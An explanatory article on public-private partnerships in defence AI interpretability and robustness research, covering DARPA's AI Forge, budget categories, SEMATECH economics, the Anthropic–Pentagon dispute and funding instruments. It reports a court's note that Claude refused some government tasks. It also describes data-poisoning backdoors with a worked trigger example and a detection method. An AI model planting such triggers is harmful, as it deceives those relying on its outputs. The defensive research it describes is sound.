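# Public-private research partnerships on AI interpretability and robustness for defence

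## What is being researched and what each party brings

In public-private research partnerships on AI interpretability and robustness for defence, governments, companies and universities share the cost and work of finding out why AI systems behave as they do and of keeping those systems working when an enemy attacks them. Armed forces want AI for tasks such as picking out vehicles in drone video or sifting intelligence reports, but the strongest models come from private companies whose customers are mostly civilian. The fullest current example is AI Forge, an American programme run by DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of American university research outside medicine. The two agencies presented it in June 2026 (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026).

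The White House gave the reason for the research in its July 2025 AI strategy, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Engineers know broadly how a large language model (the kind behind chatbots) works, but they often cannot explain why it produced a specific output. This makes it hard to predict what the model will do next, and a commander has good reason to keep an unpredictable system away from life-or-death decisions.

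### The terms, with an example of each

DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university applicants, adopts a definition of interpretability as the science of making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to humans. Some methods examine a model's internal calculations, while others treat it as a black box and study only its inputs and outputs. Suppose a model identifies a missile launcher in a satellite photograph. An interpretability method might reveal that tyre tracks beside the vehicle drove the verdict, and the analyst would then know to distrust an alarm over a muddy farm. DARPA criticises many current methods for offering only correlations, which in this case would show that the tracks were associated with the verdict but not whether they caused it. A causal test would involve removing only the tracks from the photograph and checking whether the verdict changes.

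A system is reliable if it consistently does its intended job in the conditions it actually meets, when nobody is trying to break it. An unreliable classifier (a model that sorts images into categories) may learn to recognise vehicles from summer photographs and then fail on the same vehicles in snow.

Adversarial robustness is the ability to perform as intended under deliberate attack. For example, an enemy crew might paint a pattern on a lorry's roof that makes the classifier report a bus. The notice for another research programme, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, also distinguishes natural degradation in a changing environment from manipulation by an adversary who controls the input, which researchers demonstrated as early as 2014.

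Reliability and robustness are measured differently. Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to image x, y the correct label, and A(x) all the versions of x that an attacker could produce, including x itself. Reliability is the probability that f(x) = y for an ordinary image from the expected conditions. Robustness is the probability that f(x′) = y for *every* x′ in A(x). This is a much harder test because an attacker, unlike snow, looks for the model's weak points, and one successful alteration is enough to fail it. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 test images correctly, and a painted pattern can fool it on 60 of those 95, it scores 95% on reliability and 35% on robustness.

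AI security is broader still. It means protecting the model, its training data, its software, its communication links, and its weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour). If an intruder with a stolen password copies a classifier's weights from a contractor's server, the classifier's answers do not change, but the enemy can now practise attacks on a private copy indefinitely. DARPA uses "secure" for the result that robustness research should achieve, and extends that research to the whole path from model to mission, so "security" and "robustness" often cover the same work.

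Assurance is evidence good enough to justify trusting a system for a particular mission. For example, an officer deciding whether a drone may use its classifier to point out vehicles in a convoy at night needs results from night tests, a record of attempts to fool the classifier, some account of what it responds to, and limits on its use. Engineers call this evidence, together with the argument that connects it to the decision, an assurance case. The same evidence might justify using the classifier in a daylight search for a lost patrol but fall well short for night targeting.

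DARPA also funds research on AI control, a related field that covers techniques for making systems reliably do what people intend and for stopping or correcting them when they do not.

### Where the research sits on the defence spending scale

The Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025, divides its spending on research, development, test and evaluation into eight "budget activities", coded 6.1 to 6.8. The Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2022) defines these activities, and the defence contracting rules use its definitions to define "research and development" (*235.001 Definitions*). The table summarises the definitions and includes amounts from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), but excludes a separate fund for the Golden Dome missile shield.

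| Code | Stage | What the money pays for | Fiscal 2025, $bn | Fiscal 2027 request, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Knowledge, with no specific product in mind | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Ways to meet a recognised military need | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for field experiments or simulated tests | 9.8 | 17.4 |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototype systems in realistic operating conditions | 35.7 | 103.8 |
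| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering before full-rate production | 23.9 | 48.3 |
| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, installations, studies | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in service or approved for production | 51.4 | 132.8 |
| 6.8 | Software pilot programmes | Buying, building and maintaining software | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Foundational research falls under 6.1 and the more general part of 6.2, at the top of this table. A project on how a hidden behaviour is represented inside a neural network would be useful for thousands of models and commits nobody to building a particular weapon. A project on how an operator can tell that something is wrong with a model addresses a recognised need, so it looks more like 6.2. Many of the AI Forge challenges involve both kinds of work. The 6.1 or 6.2 code does not determine whether a project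 is legally "fundamental research", which governs what a team may publish.

The stages at the top of the table receive the least money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the first three stages, which the Pentagon calls science and technology, took 13% of the research and development budget in fiscal 2025. That was 2.5% of the department's whole budget, below the 3% goal that some defence experts recommend and that Congress last met in fiscal 2005. Basic research alone was under 2% of the research and development total. In the 2027 request it falls to about 0.6%, though $125 billion of that request depends on mandatory funding outside the ordinary annual appropriations; without that money, the share would be about 1%. Upgrades to fielded systems take the largest share, but federal statisticians leave them out of their research and development totals.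 According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, this is because the White House budget office set out a narrower definition of "development" in 2016.

Large AI models partly reverse the sequence these codes suggest, in which scientists understand a thing, engineers build it and soldiers use it. Companies already sell the models to millions of people, while explaining why they work is still a matter for basic research. One subject can therefore appear at several stages at once. In fiscal 2026 the Army had separate lines for AI and machine learning at 6.1 ($17.0 million), 6.2 ($13.7 million) and 6.3 ($37.5 million). The 2027 request includes no money for any of the three, though the Army may only have moved the work under other headings.

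### What each party has, and what it is short of

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have the models, the computing power to train and run them, and engineers who know how the parts fit together. Outsiders find these resources hard to replace. A researcher who wants to know which internal mechanism caused a decision usually needs the model's weights, and sometimes its training data, but an ordinary customer gets only its answers.

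Companies have little contact with military problems and little commercial reason to seek it. DARPA's applicant guide lists requirements that office assistants don't face, including decisions faster than human oversight allows, connections to old equipment and strict certification. DARPA argues that these areas stay underfunded because they promise no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA is making a case for its own programme, and its argument doesn't show that companies neglect interpretability altogether. Companies have their own reasons to study why their chatbots misbehave, but far less reason to study a small classifier on an aircraft whose radio link the enemy is jamming.

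Universities have researchers who can spend years on a question without having to deliver a product, and students who will later work for the other two parties. They also usually publish their results, which lets outsiders check them. But they are short of nearly everything expensive, including large-scale computing, which often requires a long-term contract with a big cloud company. AGORA's copy of the AI strategy describes such contracts as far beyond the budgets of most academics. The same strategy calls open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, essential for academic research. However, the open-weight models a team can get may differ from the models the military wants to use.

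Universities also depend on government funding. An older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that universities received $1.6 billion of the Pentagon's $2.8 billion for basic research in fiscal 2021. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) reports that the administration has proposed cutting defence basic research by 9% and NSF by 54.7%. Congress decides the final amounts, but a university planning a five-year research group still has to take the proposed cuts seriously.

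Governments bring the missions, the operational data, the money, and the legal authority to approve or reject a system for service. Footage from real operations is the best test of a military classifier, but much of it is secret, so the government may be unable to share the images a research team needs.

Governments are short of frontier models and the computing power behind them. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a 2027 request for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, which had no funding in the two previous years. If Congress grants the request, the infrastructure will cost about twice as much as all the Pentagon's basic research. It would also not fill the gaps in the science. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), which reports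 a $3.9 million SABER contract, notes that the military lacks effective techniques for assessing the vulnerabilities of AI systems it has already deployed.

Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, says the most interesting work combines large scale with deep research, and calls it "something that is difficult to pursue in either environment alone". The difficulty varies considerably by project.

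### A worked example: the backdoor detector

A university team might want to build a detector for backdoors in image classifiers. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually through its training data, and that a particular trigger sets off. For example, an attacker could add a few pictures of tanks to a training set, each with a small yellow square on the hull and the label "lorry", so that the model learns to associate yellow squares with lorries. Routine testing would miss this, because ordinary test pictures contain no yellow squares and the model does as well on them as a clean one would. Months later, a crew could put a yellow square on a real tank, and the model would classify it as a lorry.

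DARPA thinks it is probably unworkable to check the training data of models that learn from internet-scale collections, partly because a very small number of manipulated files can be enough to create a backdoor. It therefore asks for tests that detect a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the poisoned data.

To do this, the team's detector takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to almost any picture. In a clean model the patch usually has to be large. If a tiny patch works for "lorry" and for no other label, the detector raises an alarm. The search is much quicker with the weights, because the team can use them to calculate how each small change to the patch affects the answer. Without them, the team has to send in many pictures and watch the labels.

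In version one, the team studies public models. It downloads them, plants backdoors in half the copies and leaves the rest alone. Because it knows which are which, it can score the detector exactly. Say the detector catches 90% of the backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 5% of the clean ones. That sounds good, but the value of an alarm depends on how common backdoors are. If one model in 100 has one, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

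(0.90 × 0.01) ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 15%.

A clean result is more useful because it lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 100 to roughly one in 940. The detector is therefore much better at supporting trust than at proving sabotage, at least while the one-in-100 figure holds. The first version requires little from a company or an army. It is ordinary basic or applied research (US defence budget categories 6.1 and 6.2), and publishing it reveals nothing about any system in use.

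Version two runs the detector on a company's unreleased model. The team now needs the company's permission, probably its computers, and some help from its engineers. The form of the detector it can run depends on whether it gets the model's weights or only its answers. The results are also harder to score. If the detector finds nothing, the model may be clean, or the detector may not work on models of this kind. The only way to tell is to plant a known backdoor in a copy, which the company must agree to. If the detector finds something, the company learns of a flaw in its product before launch, and the team has a result that the company may not want its rivals or customers to read.

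Version three examines the classifier aboard a drone in service. It resembles SABER, a program in which, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, a team of friendly attackers tests autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could be in the field within one to three years. Trials on the drone would be 6.3 work or later, and building the detector into an update for the whole fleet would be 6.7. The classifier is probably small enough to run on the aircraft's own computer, and its pictures come from military cameras. The one-in-100 figure from version one no longer applies, because nobody knows how often a capable enemy has tampered with models like this one. Only the armed forces can supply the drone, the footage and the authority to act on an alarm. Anyone who reads the detector's most useful output, the patch itself, learns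 how to hide a tank from that drone until the software changes.

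## The case for paying jointly, and the objections to it

To test a backdoor detector on a drone in service, a team needs a university's patience, a company's engineers and an army's footage. That explains why the three might work together. It doesn't explain why a government should pay for research that a company could fund itself, or why a company should contribute to something the military wants. The argument for splitting the bill has five premises:

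1. Defence needs AI with properties that commercial customers do not pay for.
2. Research into those properties benefits people who did not fund it, so each company does too little.
3. Public money adds to what companies spend on research instead of replacing it.
4. A military sponsor can choose the questions without narrowing the science.
5. The parties will stay committed long enough to finish.

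The first premise is about half true. The third has the most data behind it, though the data are less reliable than they appear. The fifth became much harder to support in 2026.

### What commercial customers already pay for

DARPA's argument about missing commercial payoff, which NSF repeats, is hard to reconcile with what companies publish, at least as a claim about whole fields of research. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a method for tracing the intermediate steps a language model takes to reach an answer, and it soon released tools that let outsiders do the same with open-weight models. In November 2025 OpenAI published work on small models trained with most of their internal connections set to zero, which leaves mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. Companies also fund security research. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan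 Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. Eight frontier AI companies also attended the January 2026 workshop that helped to settle the AI Forge research list, which suggests they are interested in the subject.

Companies whose customers let a model read their email and spend their money have a clear motive to find any hidden trigger in it before an attacker does.

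The premise is more convincing if we ask of each property whether a bank would pay for it. DARPA wants records that show an operator exactly which model is running and what has changed since the last version. A bank wants them too, especially if it lets AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) move money between accounts. It would also pay to find out why an agent took a strange series of actions. But it would pay little to learn whether an agent can work with secret and unclassified files without mixing them, and it has no use for a drone classifier that withstands enemy jamming.

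There is still a case for public money in the areas where the bank would pay. Companies choose which results to publish, and they know their own models better than anyone who might check their claims. An officer who has to justify trusting a model needs evidence from somebody who isn't selling it. DARPA also proposes only temporary funding, meant to reduce the risk of these problems enough for frontier AI companies to invest in them.

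So the official premise is defensible only in a narrower form. Defence needs a few things that nobody else will buy, and it needs others sooner, or with more independent evidence, than the market will supply them. If those who pick the projects fund questions a bank would have paid for, much of the money may buy research that would have happened anyway.

### Why each company waits for the others

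Suppose a dependable backdoor detector would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of eight model companies. No company would build it alone, because it would lose $7 million, but together they would gain $14 million, before counting the benefit to armies and hospitals. More generally, if the research costs c and is worth bᵢ to party i, a party acting alone pays only when bᵢ exceeds c, but the research is worth doing whenever the sum of all the bᵢ exceeds c. A lot of useful research can meet the second condition without meeting the first.

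Even if companies agree to share the cost, each still has an incentive to let the others pay. If seven companies pay, each spends about $1.4 million and still comes out ahead, while the eighth gets the published detector for nothing. Economists call this free-riding. They call something like the published detector a public good, because one user's benefit takes nothing from the others and nobody can easily exclude those who didn't pay.

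The best-studied attempt to deal with this in an industry the Pentagon cared about is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in 1987, when Japanese producers were taking their markets. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), its budget was about $200 million a year, of which the government paid just under half through DARPA. Members paid 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. They also lent the consortium about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for between six and 30 months each.

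SEMATECH originally protected its members against free-riders. An equipment maker that developed a product with its help could not sell that product to non-members for a year, and only members could license the consortium's knowledge for the first two years. These restrictions gave companies a reason to pay dues, but they also kept the results from other firms whose taxes helped fund them. Non-members and equipment makers objected fiercely, and SEMATECH suspended the one-year ban in late 1991. A programme that publishes everything can't offer its corporate members exclusive access to results, so they need some other reason to contribute, such as a say in the research questions or an early look at students they might hire.

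Irwin and Klenow object that free-riding may not be the main problem, and they distinguish two reasons for a consortium. Under their "commitment" hypothesis, it binds its members to fund research whose benefits leak to others, and a subsidy makes sense because companies would otherwise hold back. Under their "sharing" hypothesis, it only saves them from duplicating each other's work. If 14 companies each plan to buy and test the same machine, they can buy and test one together, and they have reason to do so without a subsidy.

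Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reply that this distinction is too sharp. An inventor can seldom charge every user what an invention is worth to them, so companies may do too little research even if none of it leaks. They add that patent races can have the opposite effect and lead to too much research. In the theory they survey, companies that set their research budgets jointly spend more than they would separately if spillovers are large, and less if spillovers are small.

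The second premise is therefore a claim about particular results, and it holds for some AI research much better than for the rest. A published test of whether an explanation matches what a model computed would be useful to every developer, and none could keep the benefit to itself. But a company that can stop strangers from hijacking its chatbot can keep the method secret and advertise the protection, so rivals have good reason to compete over such defences. Policymakers call the first kind of work pre-competitive research, meaning that rivals can share the results because none expects to win customers by keeping them. NSF says that such research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies, but calls this a hypothesis.

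### What SEMATECH did to its members' spending

Irwin and Klenow also tried to measure whether SEMATECH's public money added to private research. They compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each firm's usual level, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide changes over time. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's 14 members because it was limited to firms whose main business was semiconductors.

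They estimated that members' research spending fell by 1 to 1.8 percentage points of sales, depending on the method and the years. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they calculated that members were spending about $300 million a year less, including their dues, than they would have without the consortium. That was 9% of the research spending of all the firms in the sample.

Taxpayers put in $100 million a year, and companies cut their own research spending by $300 million. This could be read as a failure, but Irwin and Klenow read it as evidence for sharing. They argue that the companies got the same knowledge without duplicating each other's research. If so, the country was about $200 million a year better off after the subsidy. But companies with this much to gain shouldn't have needed a subsidy.

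A formula in their paper makes the logic easier to follow. Let I be what a member spends on research in-house, C the total of all members' dues, s the government's match (1 if it pays dollar for dollar), and θ the value to that member of a dollar of shared research compared with a dollar of its own. The member's effective research is then

E = I + (1 + s) × θ × C

With 14 equal members each paying 1% of sales, C equals 14% of one member's sales, and the government's match doubles this to 28%. A member can therefore keep E unchanged while cutting its in-house research by 28θ% of sales. Its total research spending, including the 1% dues, then falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. Setting this equal to the estimated fall of 1.4% of sales gives θ ≈ 0.086.

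So a dollar of shared research would have been worth only about nine cents to each member. Membership was still a bargain, because each member got $28 of shared research for every dollar it paid in. Without the government's match, it would have got $14 of research, worth about $1.20 by this rough arithmetic, so membership would still have been worth slightly more than it cost.

Public funding for SEMATECH ended in fiscal 1996, and Flamm and Wang report that its members then contributed more than they had before. When Flamm and Wang wrote, the consortium had 13 corporate members, five of them foreign. They regard the members' continued funding as the only certain finding about the consortium, since the end of the subsidy in effect tested whether members would keep paying.

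Flamm and Wang are much more sceptical of Irwin and Klenow's $300 million estimate. They obtained some of the original data and reran the analysis. Irwin and Klenow's table had its headings swapped, so the estimates labelled as shares of sales were really shares of assets, and a published fall of 1.04 points should have been 0.01. On the corrected figures for the whole period, members' research spending fell by about 1.5 percentage points of sales if larger firms count for more, but hardly at all if every firm counts equally. The $300 million estimate therefore holds up only under the first weighting. Flamm and Wang also found that 12 of the 71 firms neither made nor designed chips. Adding 46 firms and five more years of data should have made the estimates more precise, but the margins of error grew. They conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but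 that this can't settle whether it deserved a subsidy.

Part of the reason is that shared research can make private research worthwhile. Suppose two companies must each spend $30 million on the same test data and measuring tools before spending $20 million on a product of their own that will bring in $45 million. Working separately, each would spend $50 million to earn $45 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and makes a $10 million profit, and total research rises from nothing to $70 million. The Irwin and Klenow formula rules this out because it treats shared research as a substitute for the research a company does alone.

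Evidence on defence research in general is more encouraging. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, studied industries across OECD countries and individual firms in France. Because governments may give money to industries that are already growing, they used predicted changes in defence research budgets to isolate the effect of the funding. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% rise in privately funded research, and productivity rose as well. Private research also increased in the same industry in other countries, which is welcome if those countries are allies but less so if they are rivals.

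Applying that percentage directly to AI would be a mistake. Where the government and industry each spend $100 million, an extra $10 million of public money would bring in $5 million to $6 million of private money. Where industry spends 100 times as much as the government, the same $10 million would bring in at least $500 million, which is implausible. The average describes whole industries, many of them selling to the government, so it is a poor guide to university projects that examine a company's model. The most likely waste in those projects is that a university does work a company's own team was about to do. Public money therefore adds most where no commercial customer was going to pay for the work.

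### Who chooses the questions

Critics of military funding would object even if all the money were additional. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, set out much of their case with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker in *Mind the Gap* (2024). The paper argued that debate about dangerous AI had focused on hypothetical cases, such as help with biological weapons, and had drawn attention away from armies' existing use of these models for surveillance and choosing targets. It also argued that commercial models learn from personal data that nobody can reliably remove afterwards, and that their very large training sets expose them to attack. It proposed keeping commercial models separate from military systems.

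On that view, a programme that explains models to their operators starts with the wrong people. DARPA says it wants to equip "personnel" to understand a model's reasoning. The farmer whose muddy yard looks like a missile site also has an interest in that reasoning, but he isn't among the personnel and has no research budget. Over a few years, funding decides which problems have good test data, which ones doctoral students learn to work on, and which ones count as part of the field. Some professors would also struggle to turn down defence money when the White House has proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half.

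The critics' best argument, though, is that making a system more reliable can lead people to use it more, so that it claims more victims even though each use is safer. If research halves the rate at which a targeting aid makes mistakes, and commanders who now have a reason to trust it use it three times as often, the number of mistakes goes up by half.

The reply to this objection is that armies are already buying these systems. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's models, and pressing for the right to use them for any lawful purpose, even though the science of interpretability is still in a poor state. If universities refuse to study military AI, armies will probably still fly drones that use it, and the officers in charge will know less about when the drones fail. Open results are also useful outside the military. Researchers can use the method that finds a yellow-square backdoor in a tank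 classifier to look for one in software that reads hospital scans, and critics can use the same published method to show that a military system isn't fit for use.

The strength of this reply depends on whether a bad result can block a system. If the evidence reaches an officer who is free to refuse the system, the research is one of the strongest tools the critics could ask for. But the critics are right about the purpose of the research if the evidence arrives as paperwork after the purchase.

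There is some evidence on the narrower point that a military sponsor's control over topics affects how much new work it gets. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied the US Air Force's research awards to small firms. The Air Force had traditionally run competitions on very specific topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Among 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award before, the study compared those that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost.

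An open award raised the chance that the military later bought from the firm by 11.4 percentage points, the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points and the chance of a patent by 8.9 points. An award on a specified topic had none of these effects, but it made the firm more likely to win another award of the same sort. The difference wasn't only due to which firms applied, because vaguer topics in the traditional competitions also led to more patents.

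These were small companies doing applied work, and patents are a poor measure of progress in understanding neural networks. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution when sponsors choose research topics themselves. AI Forge's challenges are far broader than silver paint, and the agencies plan to revisit them every six months. But government officials and companies agreed on the list before the programme asked universities what they could do. That is a reasonable way to learn what the military needs, though it may not identify the problems that researchers are ready to solve.

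### Whether the parties stay

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that the consortium had drifted from developing better ways to make chips towards giving cash to equipment companies. The budget supports their complaint. Projects with equipment makers took about $130 million of $233 million in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. The departures were orderly because any member that wanted to leave had to give two years' notice.

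The 2026 break between the Pentagon and Anthropic was over how the department could use Claude. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Claude had been in use in federal contracting since 2024, and Anthropic won its first direct contract with the department in 2025. The two sides then negotiated over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. The department held that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy, provided the use is legal, while Anthropic held that these two uses were unsafe whatever the law allowed.

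On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wrote that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Days later his department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

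Anthropic won in California on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Department of Defense was free to choose another supplier but had gone much further to punish the company for criticising it in public. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she pointed out that shortly before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel the company to supply its technology, which would have treated it as essential.

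Anthropic lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and that the parties had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Because Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model, the majority thought it reasonable for the department to fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had passed the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company openly building safety limits into its product was a different matter.

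Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The court held that the law before it required only a reasonable fear of risk. The exclusion therefore remains in force for the department's own systems and for its contractors' work on them.

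Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government had opposed the request. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

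A defender of joint research can fairly say that this was a dispute over a sale. A university team that studies why a model misreads photographs doesn't need the right to use it for every lawful purpose, and a company might welcome the study while refusing weapons work. But the research and the sale are not completely separate. The appeals court's reasoning depended on Anthropic's ability to train limits into Claude, and much AI control research studies techniques for training such limits into models. Every frontier AI company has this ability, and a company that publishes good research on making its model refuse requests is also publishing evidence of it.

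The dispute also shows unusually clearly why the research matters. Judge Lin called Claude no riskier than any other "black box" model, while the appeals court accepted the department's fear of what Claude might do in battle. Neither court had an independent test that could show when a trained restriction would take effect. Such a test would have shown both sides how the disputed restrictions worked in practice, though it would not have settled who gets to set the limits.

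The practical risk for a research partnership is losing access to a model too quickly to adapt. The government said its ban on commercial dealings took effect immediately, and gave its own department up to six months to move to other models. A university team halfway through a study of one company's weights can't move its results to another model in six months, and may have to start again. The team needs a promise of access that lasts as long as the project, whether or not the company and the Pentagon still do business.

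## Grants, contracts, consortia and prizes: how contributions are combined

A company's promise to let a university keep using its model until the university's project ends has to go into a legal agreement. In the United States, each kind of agreement has its own defaults on who chooses the research questions, who pays and who owns the results. The U.S. Code lets the Pentagon fund research through contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions, as well as through its own staff and other federal agencies. Separate laws cover prizes and cooperative research agreements with government laboratories.

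### Seven instruments

The three oldest instruments differ in who the work is for and how closely officials take part. An agency uses a procurement contract to buy something for its own use, such as a tested backdoor detector for the Army's drones. It uses a grant to support work that serves the public, and expects to leave the researchers alone. A cooperative agreement is like a grant, except that the agency's staff take a substantial part in the research, for example by running trials that a university can't run itself.

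A contractor that fails to deliver a working detector may have broken its contract, but a grant holder who finds out after three years that an idea doesn't work has still done the job. Nobody can promise to discover by a certain date how a neural network represents a hidden behaviour, so a grant suits that question much better than a contract.

An other transaction is a research or prototype agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Congress first allowed the Pentagon to use them in 1989. The federal procurement rules don't apply, so the parties can negotiate over inventions and data, as Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) points out in a commentary for contractors. This appeals to companies that have never sold to the military and don't want to rebuild their accounts to government standards. The appeal may be decreasing a little because, according to the law firm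 Haynes Boone, the 2026 defence act exempts "nontraditional" contractors (roughly, those with no recent defence contract under the full cost accounting rules) from several of the most burdensome requirements in ordinary contracts.

A consortium is a membership body, not a separate kind of agreement, and the word covers two different arrangements. SEMATECH's members paid dues towards research they wanted. In many newer defence consortia, members join for the chance to bid on projects the government pays for through a central manager. Routing the money through a manager can make it hard to see who ultimately receives it. In December 2024 Congress gave the Pentagon a year to set up a system to track what small and nontraditional firms receive under other transaction agreements, including those run through consortia.

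In a cooperative research agreement, a government laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment and know-how. The partner may pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. The Naval Postgraduate School, which teaches military officers, has such an agreement with the chip company NVIDIA. EIN Presswire's *Naval Postgraduate School receives funding to accelerate AI for national security challenges* describes seven AI projects, chosen from 38 proposals, that draw on NVIDIA's experts and a technology centre on campus. The school's foundation, which is not part of the government, provided $825,000 for the projects.

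In a prize competition, contestants choose their own methods and bear most of the risk, and the organisers pay only those who do well.

The table gives the usual arrangement for unclassified research. The parties can change much of it when they write the agreement.

| Instrument | Who chooses the work | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Researchers, within topics the agency sets | Agency | University | Normally nobody |
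| Cooperative agreement | Researchers and agency together | Agency, sometimes with partners | University | Normally nobody, unless the terms give the agency a say |
| Procurement contract | Agency | Agency | Contractor, subject to the government's rights of use | Agency, if the contract requires its approval |
| Other transaction | Negotiable | Agency, often with partners | Negotiable | Negotiable |
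| Consortium whose members pay | Members and public sponsors | Members and public sponsors | Usually the university, with licences for members | Members may get time to file patents first |
| Cooperative research agreement | Laboratory and partner | Each side covers its own costs; the partner may also pay the laboratory | Usually whichever side's staff made the invention; the partner can license the laboratory's share | Either side, to protect confidential information |
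| Prize | Organisers set the target, contestants the method | Contestants first, then organisers | Contestants, unless the rules require release | Contestants |

### What a grant buys

The Department of War's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative is a large, conventional grant programme that promised $150 million to 20 university teams in 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force set the subjects, and expert reviewers cut 451 short proposals to 74 full ones before choosing the winners.

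Each team gets an average of $7.5 million over five years, or $1.5 million a year. The 20 teams include researchers from 57 institutions, so the average institution gets a little over half a million dollars a year. That is enough to support a professor and a small group of students and junior researchers, but not to train anything close to a frontier model. Funding also depends on progress and on what Congress appropriates each year, so the full five years of funding are not guaranteed.

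The grant gives its holders time and considerable freedom, which matter a lot in basic research, but it doesn't come with a company as a partner. A team that wins one for interpretability research still has to persuade a company to share a model's weights, and the company has no stake in the project unless the team can offer it something. The department is now trying to bring researchers and companies closer. A statement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer announces a consortium for basic research in which companies and venture capital firms will take part as "observers". Observers may hear about useful results early, but the statement mentions no contribution from them.

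### Splitting the bill

Other transactions differ from grants most in cost sharing. Under section 4021 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, government funding for a research project should not exceed the total from the other parties, to the extent the Secretary of Defense finds this practicable. The government can therefore pay more than half when the main partner is a university with no money of its own.

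Prototype projects have their own rules, in section 4022, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. "Prototype" here includes a proof of concept or a trial of commercial technology for a military purpose, so a test of a backdoor detector on a drone would probably count. The half-and-half target doesn't apply. Instead, the project must meet one of four conditions:

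- At least one nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part.
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the total cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

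In a research project that follows the cost-sharing target, the government can contribute up to as much as the other parties combined. In a prototype project that relies on the one-third condition, it can contribute up to twice as much as they do.

Suppose a university and a company want to spend three years looking for backdoors in the company's unreleased model. The university's researchers will cost $5 million, independent tests $1.5 million and the company's computing $2.5 million, a total of $9 million. Under the research target, the government pays at most $4.5 million. The company can count its $2.5 million of computing, but somebody has to find another $2 million. If the same project is funded as a prototype under the one-third condition, it needs $3 million from outside the government, so the company adds only $500,000 on top of its computing.

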